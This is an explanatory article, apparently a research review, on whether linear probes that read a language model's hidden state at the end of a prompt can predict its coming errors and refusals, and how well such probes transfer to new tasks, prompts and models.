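# Do predictors of a language model's coming errors and refusals transfer to new tasks and other models?

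## Predicting what a model will do before it answers, and what it means for a predictor to transfer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and at every layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Anyone with access to the model's weights can record these hidden states. Researchers use them to train probes, which are small, usually linear classifiers that use a hidden state to predict something about the text or the model's behaviour. Training a probe doesn't change the model.

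A probe on a model's hidden state at the end of a question can often predict, before the model starts its reply, whether the reply will be right, wrong or a refusal. With a reliable forecast, a system could send a stronger model or a person any question the original model would fail, without first generating the bad answer. But researchers normally train such a probe on one model answering one collection of questions, and it is much less clear whether the probe works on other kinds of questions or other models. Published results are mixed, partly because studies use "transfer" to mean different things.

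### The state at the end of the prompt

Before answering, a language model processes the whole prompt in a single pass. In the usual design, each token's hidden state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's state can reflect the entire prompt. This is the prompt-final state, and there is one for every layer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) stored 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers per question for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with one vector for each of its 28 layers and one for the input to the first layer. A single linear step turns the topmost vector into the scores used to pick the first word of the answer. A pre-generation predictor is a probe that takes the prompt-final state and predicts what the model will do next.

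Other probes read later positions, so their results don't show how well a model's behavior can be predicted before it answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) probes the tokens of the answer to flag invented names, dates and citations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) predicts whether a mathematical solution will be correct from the average hidden state over its first 128 tokens. By then the model has already chosen an approach and written part of the solution, so a high score is weak evidence about what the prompt-final state contained.

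### Where the labels come from

Training a pre-generation predictor requires prompts with known outcomes, which researchers get by running the model and marking its answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) gave the model each question, stored the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, let it answer, and marked the answer right (1) or wrong (0) against a reference. They ran the models at temperature zero, meaning that the model always takes its most probable next token. With random sampling, the same question can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, so a single mark would be a noisy label. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), the label for each of 444 programming tasks is whether the model's first attempt is correct. These labels are specific to the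 model that answered, because another model may fail a question that this one gets right.

Studies differ in how they grade refusals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as an error. Kazei used three labels and had Qwen3-1.7B judge its own 784 answers, which gave 235 correct, 402 wrong and 147 refusals. A second automatic grader, which had web search, was stricter but agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). How refusals are graded can matter a good deal, because models differ so much in how often they refuse. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about famous and obscure subjects, Llama 3.2 3B refused 62.9% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 1.7%. A probe meant to predict correctness on the Llama model might therefore mostly predict refusals. When Kazei dropped the refusals to check this, the probe kept most of its lead over the best text baseline, a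 predictor given the question's wording but no hidden states. The lead fell from 24.9 to 20.8 percentage points.

There are also two kinds of refusal. In a knowledge refusal, the model declines because it does not know the answer or because the question has none. In a safety refusal, it declines because the request breaks a safety, privacy or policy rule. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote matched prompts for both kinds, each with a nearly identical control that a model should answer. They kept only the 213 sets on which all six of their models refused and answered as intended. This filter ties the labels to actual behaviour but also removes borderline cases, so accuracies on these sets probably overstate how well a probe would do on ordinary requests.

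Some much-cited probes classify the prompt rather than forecast the model's behaviour. The probe in Tsatsos (2026), *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reads the average hidden state over the last eight prompt tokens to separate unsafe from safe requests. It uses labels that came with the test prompts, regardless of what the model would have done with them. Such results are therefore much better evidence about how probes transfer than about whether forecasts of behaviour do.

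### Two simple probes

The simplest probe subtracts one average from another. Let μ₁ be the mean prompt-final state over questions the model got right and μ₀ the mean over those it got wrong. The vector w = μ₁ − μ₀ is a direction in hidden-state space, and a new state h gets the score

score(h) = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖

where m is the midpoint between the two means. A high score places the state on the "right answer" side. Because the method only takes averages it needs little data: Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got usable directions from as few as 160 questions.

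Logistic regression also produces a direction w and an offset b. It chooses them so that w·h + b, mapped to the range 0 to 1 by an S-shaped curve, matches the observed labels as closely as possible. Unlike the first method, it accounts for how widely the states scatter around their means. Kazei's version rescales every coordinate and compresses the state to 16 numbers before fitting.

Either way, the probe's score depends only on where a state lies along w. Both methods also require choosing a layer, and the best one varies. For trivia questions, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The chosen layer is part of the predictor, so a strict test of transfer keeps both it and w fixed.

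### Scores, grids and retention

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Accuracy is harder to interpret because it depends on the threshold and on how common each outcome is. Qwen3-1.7B answered 30% of Kazei's questions correctly, so a rule that always predicts failure is 70% accurate.

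A within-dataset score is a probe's performance on held-out items from the dataset it was trained on. A transfer score is its performance on another dataset, task or model, without retraining. Scores for several datasets can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The within-dataset scores lie on the diagonal and the transfer scores everywhere else. The small grid below, from Son and colleagues, shows accuracy at telling refused prompts from their controls for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the prompt-final state, where guessing gives 0.5.

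| Trained on | Tested on knowledge refusals | Tested on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | 0.947 | 0.589 |
| Safety refusals | 0.847 | 0.818 |

Each row shows how one probe scores on the kind of refusal it was trained on and on a different kind. The probe trained on knowledge refusals drops from 0.947 to 0.589. The probe trained on safety refusals rises from 0.818 to 0.847 when tested on knowledge refusals, but it still loses accuracy relative to the probe trained on knowledge refusals, which reaches 0.947 on the same prompts. The safety probe's score rises because those prompts are easier to separate. Comparing scores within a column is usually fairer because the test items stay the same.

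Retention turns the comparison into a single number:

retention = (transfer score − baseline) / (within-dataset score − baseline)

A retention figure is hard to interpret without its reference score and baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, the probe trained on safety refusals retains 109% of the advantage it had in its original setting, or 78% of the advantage that a probe trained in the new setting would have. When the model changes, the reference is the same-model score instead of the within-dataset score. Bakker and Louizos measure AUROC above 0.5 and report that, on average, at least 85% survives a change of model. Kazei measures accuracy above the majority rule, averaged over a grid of three question sets, and finds that correctness probes retain 81% on Llama 3.2 3B, −14% on Qwen3-1.7B and −54% on Gemma 2 2B. A negative figure means that the transferred probes did worse on average than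 always guessing the more common outcome.

### What can change between training and use

At least five things can differ between the setting that trained a probe and the one where somebody wants to use it.

- **Topic.** The questions have the same form and a new subject, as when a probe trained on general trivia meets questions about which country a city is in.
- **Task format.** The model must now pick from options, write out a calculation or produce a program. Multiple choice alters the labels too, because a lucky guess counts as a success; Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided it for that reason.
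- **Prompt wording.** The question stays the same while the instructions, worked examples or chat formatting around it change. A small edit can matter here, since the prompt-final state belongs to whatever token happens to come last.
- **Behaviour.** A probe trained on one outcome, such as safety refusals, has to predict another, such as knowledge refusals.
- **Model.** The prompts stay the same and a different model answers them.

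Real tests often change several of these at once. Going from trivia to GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, changes the subject, the length of the answer and the kind of work required, so a low transfer score could be due to any of these changes.

"Transfer to another model" covers two very different operations. In the first, a researcher takes a trained probe and applies it to the hidden states of a second model. This is straightforward only when the two models are closely related. Tsatsos could apply probes unchanged to models that other developers had trained further from the same base, because the width, layers and tokenization all matched. The unrelated models that Bakker and Louizos tested on trivia have hidden states of between 2,048 and 4,096 numbers, and even at equal width there is no reason for the 500th number in one model to correspond to the 500th in another. The researcher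 must first convert the states to a shared form, for instance by describing each one by its distances to a fixed set of example prompts, or anchors.

In the second operation, one model reads text that concerns another. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) give a question to Llama 3.1 8B, for example, record its hidden state, and train a probe on that state from scratch to predict whether Qwen2.5 7B will answer correctly. The training labels are Qwen's successes and failures, and Qwen's own hidden states are not used. *Grounding Probes* (2026) applies the same arrangement to finished text, using probes on the hidden states of four "observer" models to judge answers that other models wrote, with AUROC between 0.879 and 0.894. Such results are good evidence that the reading model's states carry useful information about the text. Reusing a trained probe would test a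 different claim, that the two models store a signal about their own coming failures in the same way, for which these results are no evidence.

### Why a good probe can fail elsewhere

A simplified model makes the behaviour of transfer scores less mysterious. Suppose that the hidden states before right answers and before wrong answers form two clouds, each with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread. The clouds have the same covariance matrix S, which describes how far they extend in each direction, and their centres differ by a vector d. A probe w gives each state the score w·h. The average scores of the two classes then differ by w·d, and within each class the scores have variance wᵀSw. Draw one state from each class and subtract the scores: the difference has mean w·d and variance 2wᵀSw. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

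AUROC = Φ( w·d / √(2 wᵀSw) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Bianco, Boente and Pardo-Fernández (2024), in *ROC curve analysis for functional markers*, a paper on medical diagnosis, give the general version for clouds of different shape, in which the sum of the two covariance matrices replaces 2S.

If the clouds are round, with the same spread s in every direction (S = s²I), only two quantities matter: the distance between the centres in units of the spread, |d|/s, and the cosine of the angle between w and d. With |d|/s = 2 the formula gives:

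| Cosine between w and d | Angle | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.56 |
| −0.3 | 107° | 0.34 |

Training fixes the probe's direction w, but the class difference d varies between datasets. A probe that lies exactly along the class difference of its own dataset scores 0.92 there. On a second dataset, the two classes may be just as far apart but along a different line. If w has a cosine of 0.1 with that line, the probe scores 0.56, which is close to useless, while a new probe trained on the second dataset would again score 0.92. The hidden states still separate the classes, but the old probe points in the wrong direction. Random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so two directions with a cosine of 0.1 are more closely aligned than chance would explain, even though the old probe barely works on the second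 dataset.

The bottom row of the table shows a probe that does worse than chance. This happens when a feature that went with success in training goes with failure in the new data. For example, long trivia questions might be easier because they contain more hints, while long sums might be harder because they contain more steps. A probe that relies on length would then rank the sums backwards. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report a case among their text baselines, where a linear classifier receives a numerical summary of the question from a separate model. Trained to predict the successes of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B on trivia, it scored 0.790 on held-out trivia and 0.337 on simple arithmetic. That classifier uses no hidden states from the model under test, but any linear score can fail in the same way. Reversing its sign would give 0.663, but one would need labelled arithmetic questions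 to know to do so.

When the classes form round clouds, the cosine equals the share of the separation between them that a probe keeps. Measuring retention in AUROC makes the loss look smaller. At a cosine of 0.5, the probe loses half of the separation but keeps 62% of its AUROC advantage over guessing.

Real clouds are not round, so the angle between a probe and d is a less reliable guide to the probe's performance. Suppose the states have a standard deviation of 1 along one coordinate and 5 along another, and the class centres differ by 2 along the first and 4 along the second. The difference-of-means probe has a cosine of 1 with d but an AUROC of only 0.76, because most of its score comes from the noisy second coordinate. A probe that ignores that coordinate lies 63° away from d and scores 0.92. Bianco and colleagues show that the best direction is S⁻¹d, which gives the noisy coordinate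 less weight and reaches 0.94 in this example. Given enough data from clouds like these, logistic regression finds the same direction. Something similar seems to happen in practice. For probes separating refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found that the mean difference and the logistic-regression direction were 63° apart, and that the states before wrong answers were stretched out along much the same line as the mean difference.

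So a probe can transfer despite a large angle between two directions, or fail despite a small one. Tsatsos tested this on four base models and the reasoning models that DeepSeek trained from them. The further training had turned the direction between safe and unsafe requests by 30° to 35°. If the clouds were round, the old probe would keep 82% to 86% of the separation that a new probe finds. It kept 88% to 98%, and AUROC rose or fell by about 0.01 at most. With only four model families and wide uncertainty on each percentage, it is doubtful how large the excess really is. It is safer to conclude that finding out whether a probe transfers requires running it on the new data.

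### When the ranking survives and the threshold does not

To act on a forecast, someone has to choose a threshold and treat scores below it as warnings, but thresholds transfer poorly to new data. Suppose that on the original dataset the scores before wrong answers centre on −1 and those before right answers on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0 then classifies 84% of cases correctly. Now suppose that a new dataset, perhaps just through its wording, raises every score by 3. The two classes centre on 2 and 4, so nearly all scores lie above 0 and the probe almost always predicts success. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its accuracy falls to 51%. Its AUROC is still 0.92, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order.

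Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report a case where the failure to transfer was almost entirely in the threshold. For Ministral 8B, the correctness direction trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.840 on questions about cities, but its accuracy with the trivia threshold was 0.500, no better than chance. Training both the direction and the threshold on the city questions raised accuracy to 0.774. Changing the threshold alone would probably have achieved most of that gain, because under the equal-spread model an AUROC of 0.84 allows an accuracy of about 0.76 on balanced classes. In Tsatsos's tests, a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe requests in one test collection caught between 19% and 34% in another, though the ranking was also worse there.

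Retention figures based on accuracy have the same problem. The negative values that Kazei reports for Qwen and Gemma could arise because the directions do not transfer, the thresholds do not transfer, or both, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases. AUROC can show whether the ranking transfers, but a user who wants to act on the scores still has to reset the threshold using examples from the new setting.

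### Three views

Researchers who accept these definitions still disagree about what the probes detect. One view is that a model carries a general signal of coming failure, roughly a single direction that holds across tasks, and that a probe with sufficiently varied training data will find it. The usual evidence is the trivia-trained direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, which also works on several other kinds of factual question. On this view, a grid of training and test sets should show high scores nearly everywhere. A second view is that the signals are specific to the task, or even to the dataset, and each probe learns only what separates success from failure in its own training questions. High scores should then appear mainly on the grid's diagonal, where a probe is tested on the same dataset it was trained on, which is closer to what Kazei found for Gemma. (Kazei's correctness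 probes on Qwen barely beat the majority rule even on the diagonal, so their scores had little room to fall elsewhere.) The third view, which Son and colleagues defend for refusals, is that the signals combine a shared core with task-specific parts. Transfer should then be partial, and it can be asymmetric, because a probe that relies mainly on the core will transfer better than one that relies on the parts specific to its own task.

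## The case for a general signal that the model is about to be wrong

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues provide the best evidence for the general view, that one failure signal holds across tasks. They tested their trivia direction on five other sets of questions. This view dates back to at least 2022.

### An early predictor that partly transferred

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic's models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They added an extra output to each model, read it at the last token of the prompt, and trained it on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The labels came from sampling 30 answers to each question and counting how many were correct. Training adjusted the whole model along with the new output, so this was not a probe in the usual sense. The results show what a model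 can learn to predict about its own answers, which may be more than its hidden states contained before training.

The table gives AUROC for the largest model (52 billion parameters) after training on trivia alone and after training on a mix of trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a task in which the model supplies the last word of a story passage.

| Tested on | Trained on trivia | Trained on all four tasks |
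|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-trained predictor worked very well on arithmetic and only weakly on the other three tasks. Its probabilities transferred worse than its rankings. On LAMBADA, for instance, it gave nearly every question a low chance of success. Transfer improved with model size, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, but Kadavath and colleagues concluded that generalisation was only partial.

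### A direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked for a signal already present in six unmodified open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B (8B means 8 billion parameters). For each model they set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer. Scores were poor in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. They then computed the difference-of-means direction at the chosen layer from other trivia questions and applied it to prompt-final states from five new question sets. Four of these covered which country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, which country won a given Olympic event, and simple arithmetic. The fifth was GSM8K.

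They compared the direction with a linear text baseline and with verbalised confidence. To measure verbalised confidence, they asked each model how confident it was, as a percentage, that it could answer correctly. The table shows AUROC for two of the six models, with the direction and the text baseline both trained on trivia.

| Model and method | Trivia | Cities | Birth years | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
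|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, direction | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, text baseline | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, verbalised confidence | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B, direction | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B, text baseline | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B, verbalised confidence | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

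The text baseline beats the direction on trivia in five of the six models, but the direction usually does better on other tasks. Excluding GSM8K, it beats both alternatives in 22 of 24 comparisons (six models on four test sets). Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues attribute the reversal to overfitting, in which a classifier trained only on the wording learns quirks of trivia questions that don't hold elsewhere. Results from a more flexible text classifier fit that explanation. For Mistral 7B, it scored 0.90 on trivia, higher than the simple classifier, but only 0.56 on birth years, where the simple one scored 0.67.

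In one of the two exceptions, Llama 3.3 70B's verbalised confidence predicted its arithmetic results better than the trivia direction did, 0.91 to 0.84. This is some evidence against the general view, because the direction misses information about coming failures that verbalised confidence captures. But verbalised confidence is not a reliable alternative. The same model's percentages scored only 0.58 on trivia, and those of Llama 3.1 8B were close to useless on four of the six sets.

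Raw transfer scores also don't account for how predictable each set is. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate direction on each set, at the same layer, and its score there is a reference for what the trivia direction could have achieved. The retention figures below use that reference and a baseline of 0.5, and each range covers all six models.

| Test set | Direction trained on trivia | Direction trained on the test set's own questions | Retention |
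|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.81–0.90 | 75–98% |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.70–0.86 | 82–104% |
| Arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.93–0.99 | 66–80% |
| Medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.67–0.86 | 51–90% |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.70–0.74 | 0–48% |

For most of the models, the trivia direction keeps most of the advantage of a direction trained on medal questions. Its raw scores on medals are low partly because even the medal direction gets only about 0.7 in those models. On GSM8K, the trivia direction keeps less than half of the advantage in every model, although directions trained on GSM8K do about as well as the medal directions do on medals in five of the six. These percentages are probably a little generous, because the researchers chose each layer to suit trivia, and directions trained on the other tasks might score higher at another layer.

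Training on more trivia questions would not change much. A direction trained on 2,560 questions performed nearly as well as one trained on all 48,540 on almost every test set. Scores on GSM8K stayed flat regardless of the number of trivia questions, so a shortage of training data doesn't explain the failure on GSM8K.

### Why trivia may be good training data

The results depend heavily on which set of questions the researchers trained on, which wouldn't happen if every set exposed the same failure signal. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the direction trained on medals scored 0.22 on arithmetic, far below chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction trained on cities scored 0.50 on arithmetic and 0.43 on medals. The trivia direction never fell meaningfully below 0.5 on any set in any model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on a narrow set learns cues that happen to go with success in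 that set, and that the variety in trivia leaves fewer such cues to learn.

The angles between the directions fit this explanation. Directions from different narrow sets are mostly close to perpendicular, except those for cities and birth years, which have a cosine of 0.18 to 0.32. The trivia direction has a cosine of 0.30 to 0.44 with the cities direction, 0.18 to 0.30 with birth years and 0.12 to 0.32 with medals.

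A toy calculation shows how variety could produce this pattern. Suppose that, within each topic, the difference between the average state before right answers and the average state before wrong answers is the sum of a part c, which all topics share, and a part specific to the topic. The specific part is three times as long as c and unrelated to the specific part of any other topic. Directions learned from two single topics then have a cosine of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Averaging over nine topics keeps c the same and divides the length of the specific part by √9 = 3, which makes it as long as c. The cosine between the learned direction and c rises from 0.32 to 0.71, and its cosine with the direction for a new topic rises from 0.1 to 0.22. A shared signal could therefore exist but be hard to detect in any one narrow dataset.

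In real trivia, topics also differ in difficulty. If a model is good at geography and bad at opera, a direction computed from all the questions will partly separate geography from opera. Averaging removes such cues only to the extent that topics of similar difficulty have nothing else in common.

The results for arithmetic don't fit the toy calculation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trivia and arithmetic directions have a cosine of only 0.06, so with round clouds the trivia direction would score about 0.54 on arithmetic, but it scores 0.86. One possible explanation is that arithmetic questions are worded so similarly that their hidden states vary little along the trivia direction, so a small shift between right and wrong answers would separate them. If so, the near-zero cosine is weak evidence against a shared signal.

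Training on a broad range of questions also seems to matter less in larger models. The trivia direction was learned from general-knowledge questions, and the cities direction from thousands of nearly identical questions about the locations of cities. The fairest comparison uses only test sets that neither was trained on, which are GSM8K, arithmetic, medals and birth years. On these, the trivia direction averages 0.70 across the six models and the cities direction 0.66, but the trivia direction's lead comes from the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The cities direction is slightly ahead in the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 0.73 to 0.72, and leads by 0.75 to 0.70 in Llama 3.3 70B, even though the layer was chosen for trivia.

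That arguably supports the general view more than the success of trivia does, because a strong shared signal should be easy to find from almost any starting point. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues make a similar point about scale. In Llama 3.3 70B, 19 of the 30 scores for training on one set and testing on another are at least 0.70, compared with 10 in Llama 3.1 8B. It is hard to say how much of this is due to size, because the DeepSeek model has 12 such scores, the same as Mistral 7B, so the apparent trend depends on a single large model.

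The other main evidence for a general signal comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who trained on a mix of tasks. Adding three tasks to trivia raised AUROC on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752, even though GSM8K was not in the training data. However, two of the added tasks were arithmetic and programming, which are closer than trivia to GSM8K's word problems, so the gain could have come from relevant examples rather than varied ones. The broader training also turned underconfidence on GSM8K into overconfidence.

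### "I don't know" answers and the confidence reading

The instructions in these experiments required an answer in a fixed format, but some models still replied "I don't know" to many questions. These replies scored at the low end of the trivia direction, below wrong answers. The training labels alone don't explain this gap, because both kinds of failure had the same label. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction also captures confidence, and that the model declines to answer only when its confidence is very low.

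Individual answers support the same conclusion. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, and those for the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith scored lowest. One of the highest-scoring mistakes was for A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882.

Pooling refusals with errors inflates some of the scores. On the cities questions, Mistral 7B gave 4,582 right answers, 1,994 wrong answers and 3,408 replies of "I don't know", so 63% of its pooled failures were refusals. The AUROC for the pooled failures is a weighted average of the AUROCs for refusals and for wrong answers. If the direction separated refusals from right answers perfectly, it would need an AUROC of only about 0.67 on wrong answers to reach its overall 0.88. DeepSeek refused less often, 1,233 times against 2,721 wrong answers,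 and the same calculation gives an AUROC of at least 0.82 for its wrong answers. So the direction predicts more than refusals, but for Mistral the 0.88 may greatly overstate how well it predicts wrong answers.

If the probe measures confidence, that would explain why one direction predicts both refusals and errors. But such a probe gives no warning when a model is confidently wrong, and users are least likely to catch those errors.

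Confidence in this sense is also different from the percentage a model states when asked. For Llama 3.1 8B, the trivia direction scored 0.80 on trivia, while the stated percentages scored 0.50. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap inside Qwen 2.5 7B. When the model was prompted only for an answer, a linear probe on its hidden states predicted how often the model would get each question right over repeated attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. The direction for stated confidence was nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction.

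Evidence suggests that the confidence a model states after answering has more to do with its decision to answer than with whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered and stated their confidence, then later chose whether to pass the answer to a user or abstain. According to the summary in *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness, while the calibrated probabilities of the answer's tokens tracked correctness. Nobody has shown that the model's internal state at the end of the prompt separates commitment from correctness in the same way. If it does, a probe trained with many refusals counted as failures could mostly learn to predict whether the model will commit to an answer.

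### From transfer to competence

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this line of work for the claim that hidden states before generation already carry information about whether the answer will be correct. The evidence supports that claim. In the abstract of their revised paper, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues go further and call the transfer a sign of "a deeper signal than dataset-specific spurious features". Successful transfer does make it unlikely that the direction consists only of quirks of one dataset, but it doesn't show that the model represents its own competence. A feature of the questions, such as how obscure their subjects are (Darwin's year of birth is easy for almost any model), could also transfer across fact questions.

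Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by testing two 12-billion-parameter models, which had the same design but different training data, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average prediction of its own success was 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only the other got right. For the second model, the figures were 0.477 and 0.409. A predictor of general difficulty alone should not give higher scores to a model's own successes, so some of the signal is specific to the individual model. The gaps are small, however. The researchers also trained each model to predict both its own successes and the other's, with mixed results. The second model predicted its own successes better than the first model did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but the two predicted the first model's successes equally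 well.

The models' estimates also changed when the question stayed the same but the prompt included added material. The 52-billion-parameter model estimated an 18% chance that it would correctly name the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame placed before the question, the estimate rose to 78%, although the training had included only questions without added material. On GSM8K, correct hints raised the estimates more than incorrect ones did, and hints from other problems lowered them. The question's obscurity can't explain these changes because it stayed the same, so the predictor must also respond to whether the prompt contains useful information. These models were fine-tuned, though, so the results don't show that a probe on an unchanged model would behave the same way.

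A stricter test compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which controls for question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with hidden states from early in the written reasoning. Once the baseline included question difficulty, the hidden states added little to predictions across questions, but they still helped distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. The hidden state at the end of the prompt can't pass this test because it is the same for every attempt, so it can at most reflect how likely the model is to succeed.

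The GSM8K result is the hardest to reconcile with the competence reading, but the problem is not mathematics in general, since the trivia direction scores between 0.78 and 0.86 on simple arithmetic in all six models. The arithmetic questions include 5 plus 2, and the examples in the prompt include 531 times 955, so the numbers and the operation probably reveal much of the difficulty, as an obscure name does in a question about a city. A GSM8K problem is a short word problem with several steps, and the model can fail at any of them.

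The prompt format may have added to the difficulty, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The GSM8K examples showed only a final number, which encouraged the models to answer at once, and even Llama 3.3 70B solved just 36% of the problems. However, Kadavath and colleagues let their model write out its reasoning, and their trivia-trained predictor still did far worse on GSM8K than on arithmetic (0.624 against 0.928). Directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself scored 0.70 to 0.74, so failures on GSM8K are partly predictable from the end of the prompt. Yet in Llama 3.3 70B, where transfer between the other sets was strongest, the trivia direction ranked the GSM8K problems no better than chance.

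## The case that predictors are specific to one task or dataset

On this view, a probe works on a new task only when that task resembles the one it was trained on. A trivia probe can rank questions about birth years and Olympic medals because those are also trivia questions, and its failure on GSM8K math problems is the expected result. If predictors were general, that failure would be an exception that needs explaining.

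### Two studies from 2024

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, tried to predict hallucinations (fluent answers that are false or unsupported) from the query alone. Their pre-generation predictor was a small neural network, rather than the usual linear probe, and it used Llama 2 7B's hidden state at the last token of the query. They labeled the model's own answers automatically. An answer counted as sound if a checker found that it agreed with the reference and two other scores were above their medians, and as hallucinated if all three measures showed the opposite. The predictor's accuracy averaged 84% across 15 kinds of task.

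The researchers then tested it on data it had not trained on, both within one kind of task and across two.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Unseen question answering | 73.3% |
| Question answering | Translation | 65.1% |
| Translation | Unseen translation | 73.8% |
| Translation | Question answering | 37.5% |

For comparison, predictors trained and tested on the same task scored 82.6% for question answering and 76.9% for translation. The question-answering predictor also scored 78.8% on a dataset of questions from another source. Ji and colleagues concluded that the useful features are shared within a kind of task but not between kinds.

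Their evidence concerns the right token and label, but the measure is weak. The model hallucinated far more often on some kinds of task than others, so the translation predictor's 37.5% may be due to a misplaced threshold more than a bad ranking. F1, the other measure in these tests, has the same problem.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used AUROC and a much larger grid of ten datasets and four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tasks included factual recall (TriviaQA and questions about who played which film role, among others), common-sense inference (such as working out which person a pronoun refers to), arithmetic word problems, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The labels again recorded whether the model's own answer was right, and the researchers left out refusals.

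For each test set, Orgad and colleagues chose the token and layer that worked best on it. This was usually a token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a reply about the capital of Connecticut. They then trained probes at that token and layer on each of the other datasets. Most of the transfer scores were above 0.5, but none could have been below it, because they reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC.

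In a stricter test, the researchers compared each transferred probe with a score that needs no training, the lowest logit (raw score) the model gave any token of its exact answer. The probes rarely beat this score, and when they did, it was mostly between datasets that call for similar skills, such as two factual sets or two common-sense sets. The researchers concluded that models have many "skill-specific" signals of truthfulness instead of a universal one.

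This fits most of the trivia direction's successes, but not its success on simple arithmetic. Similarly, Orgad and colleagues found some transfer from trivia to their word problems above the baseline, without a matching effect in the other direction, and they had no explanation for it.

Comparing a probe with logits is a fair test of whether it has found more than the model's confidence in its words. The comparison is less relevant to forecasting, because an answer's logits don't exist until the model has written it. A predictor that only matched them, but worked before the model began answering, would still be very useful. The researchers tested the model's state at the end of the prompt mainly within datasets, where it predicted errors clearly less well than the state at the answer tokens. For the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, it scored 0.76 on trivia and 0.72 on word problems, against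 0.85 and 0.92 at the last token of the exact answer. Much of what their best probes detected therefore seems to arise while the model is answering, and that part could be more specific to the task than what is present beforehand.

### How a probe can learn which items are hard

The harder items in a training set can differ from the easier ones in topic, format or the type of name in the question, and a probe can score well just by detecting these differences.

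Suppose half of a training set is about capital cities and half is about minor film roles, and the model gets 90% of the first half right and 30% of the second. A probe that detects only the topic has an AUROC of 0.81 on this set. On a new set of only film questions, it gives every item the same score, and its AUROC is 0.5. The probe does predict errors on the original data, and somebody could use it to route questions there, but it has no information about which questions within a topic the model will get wrong.

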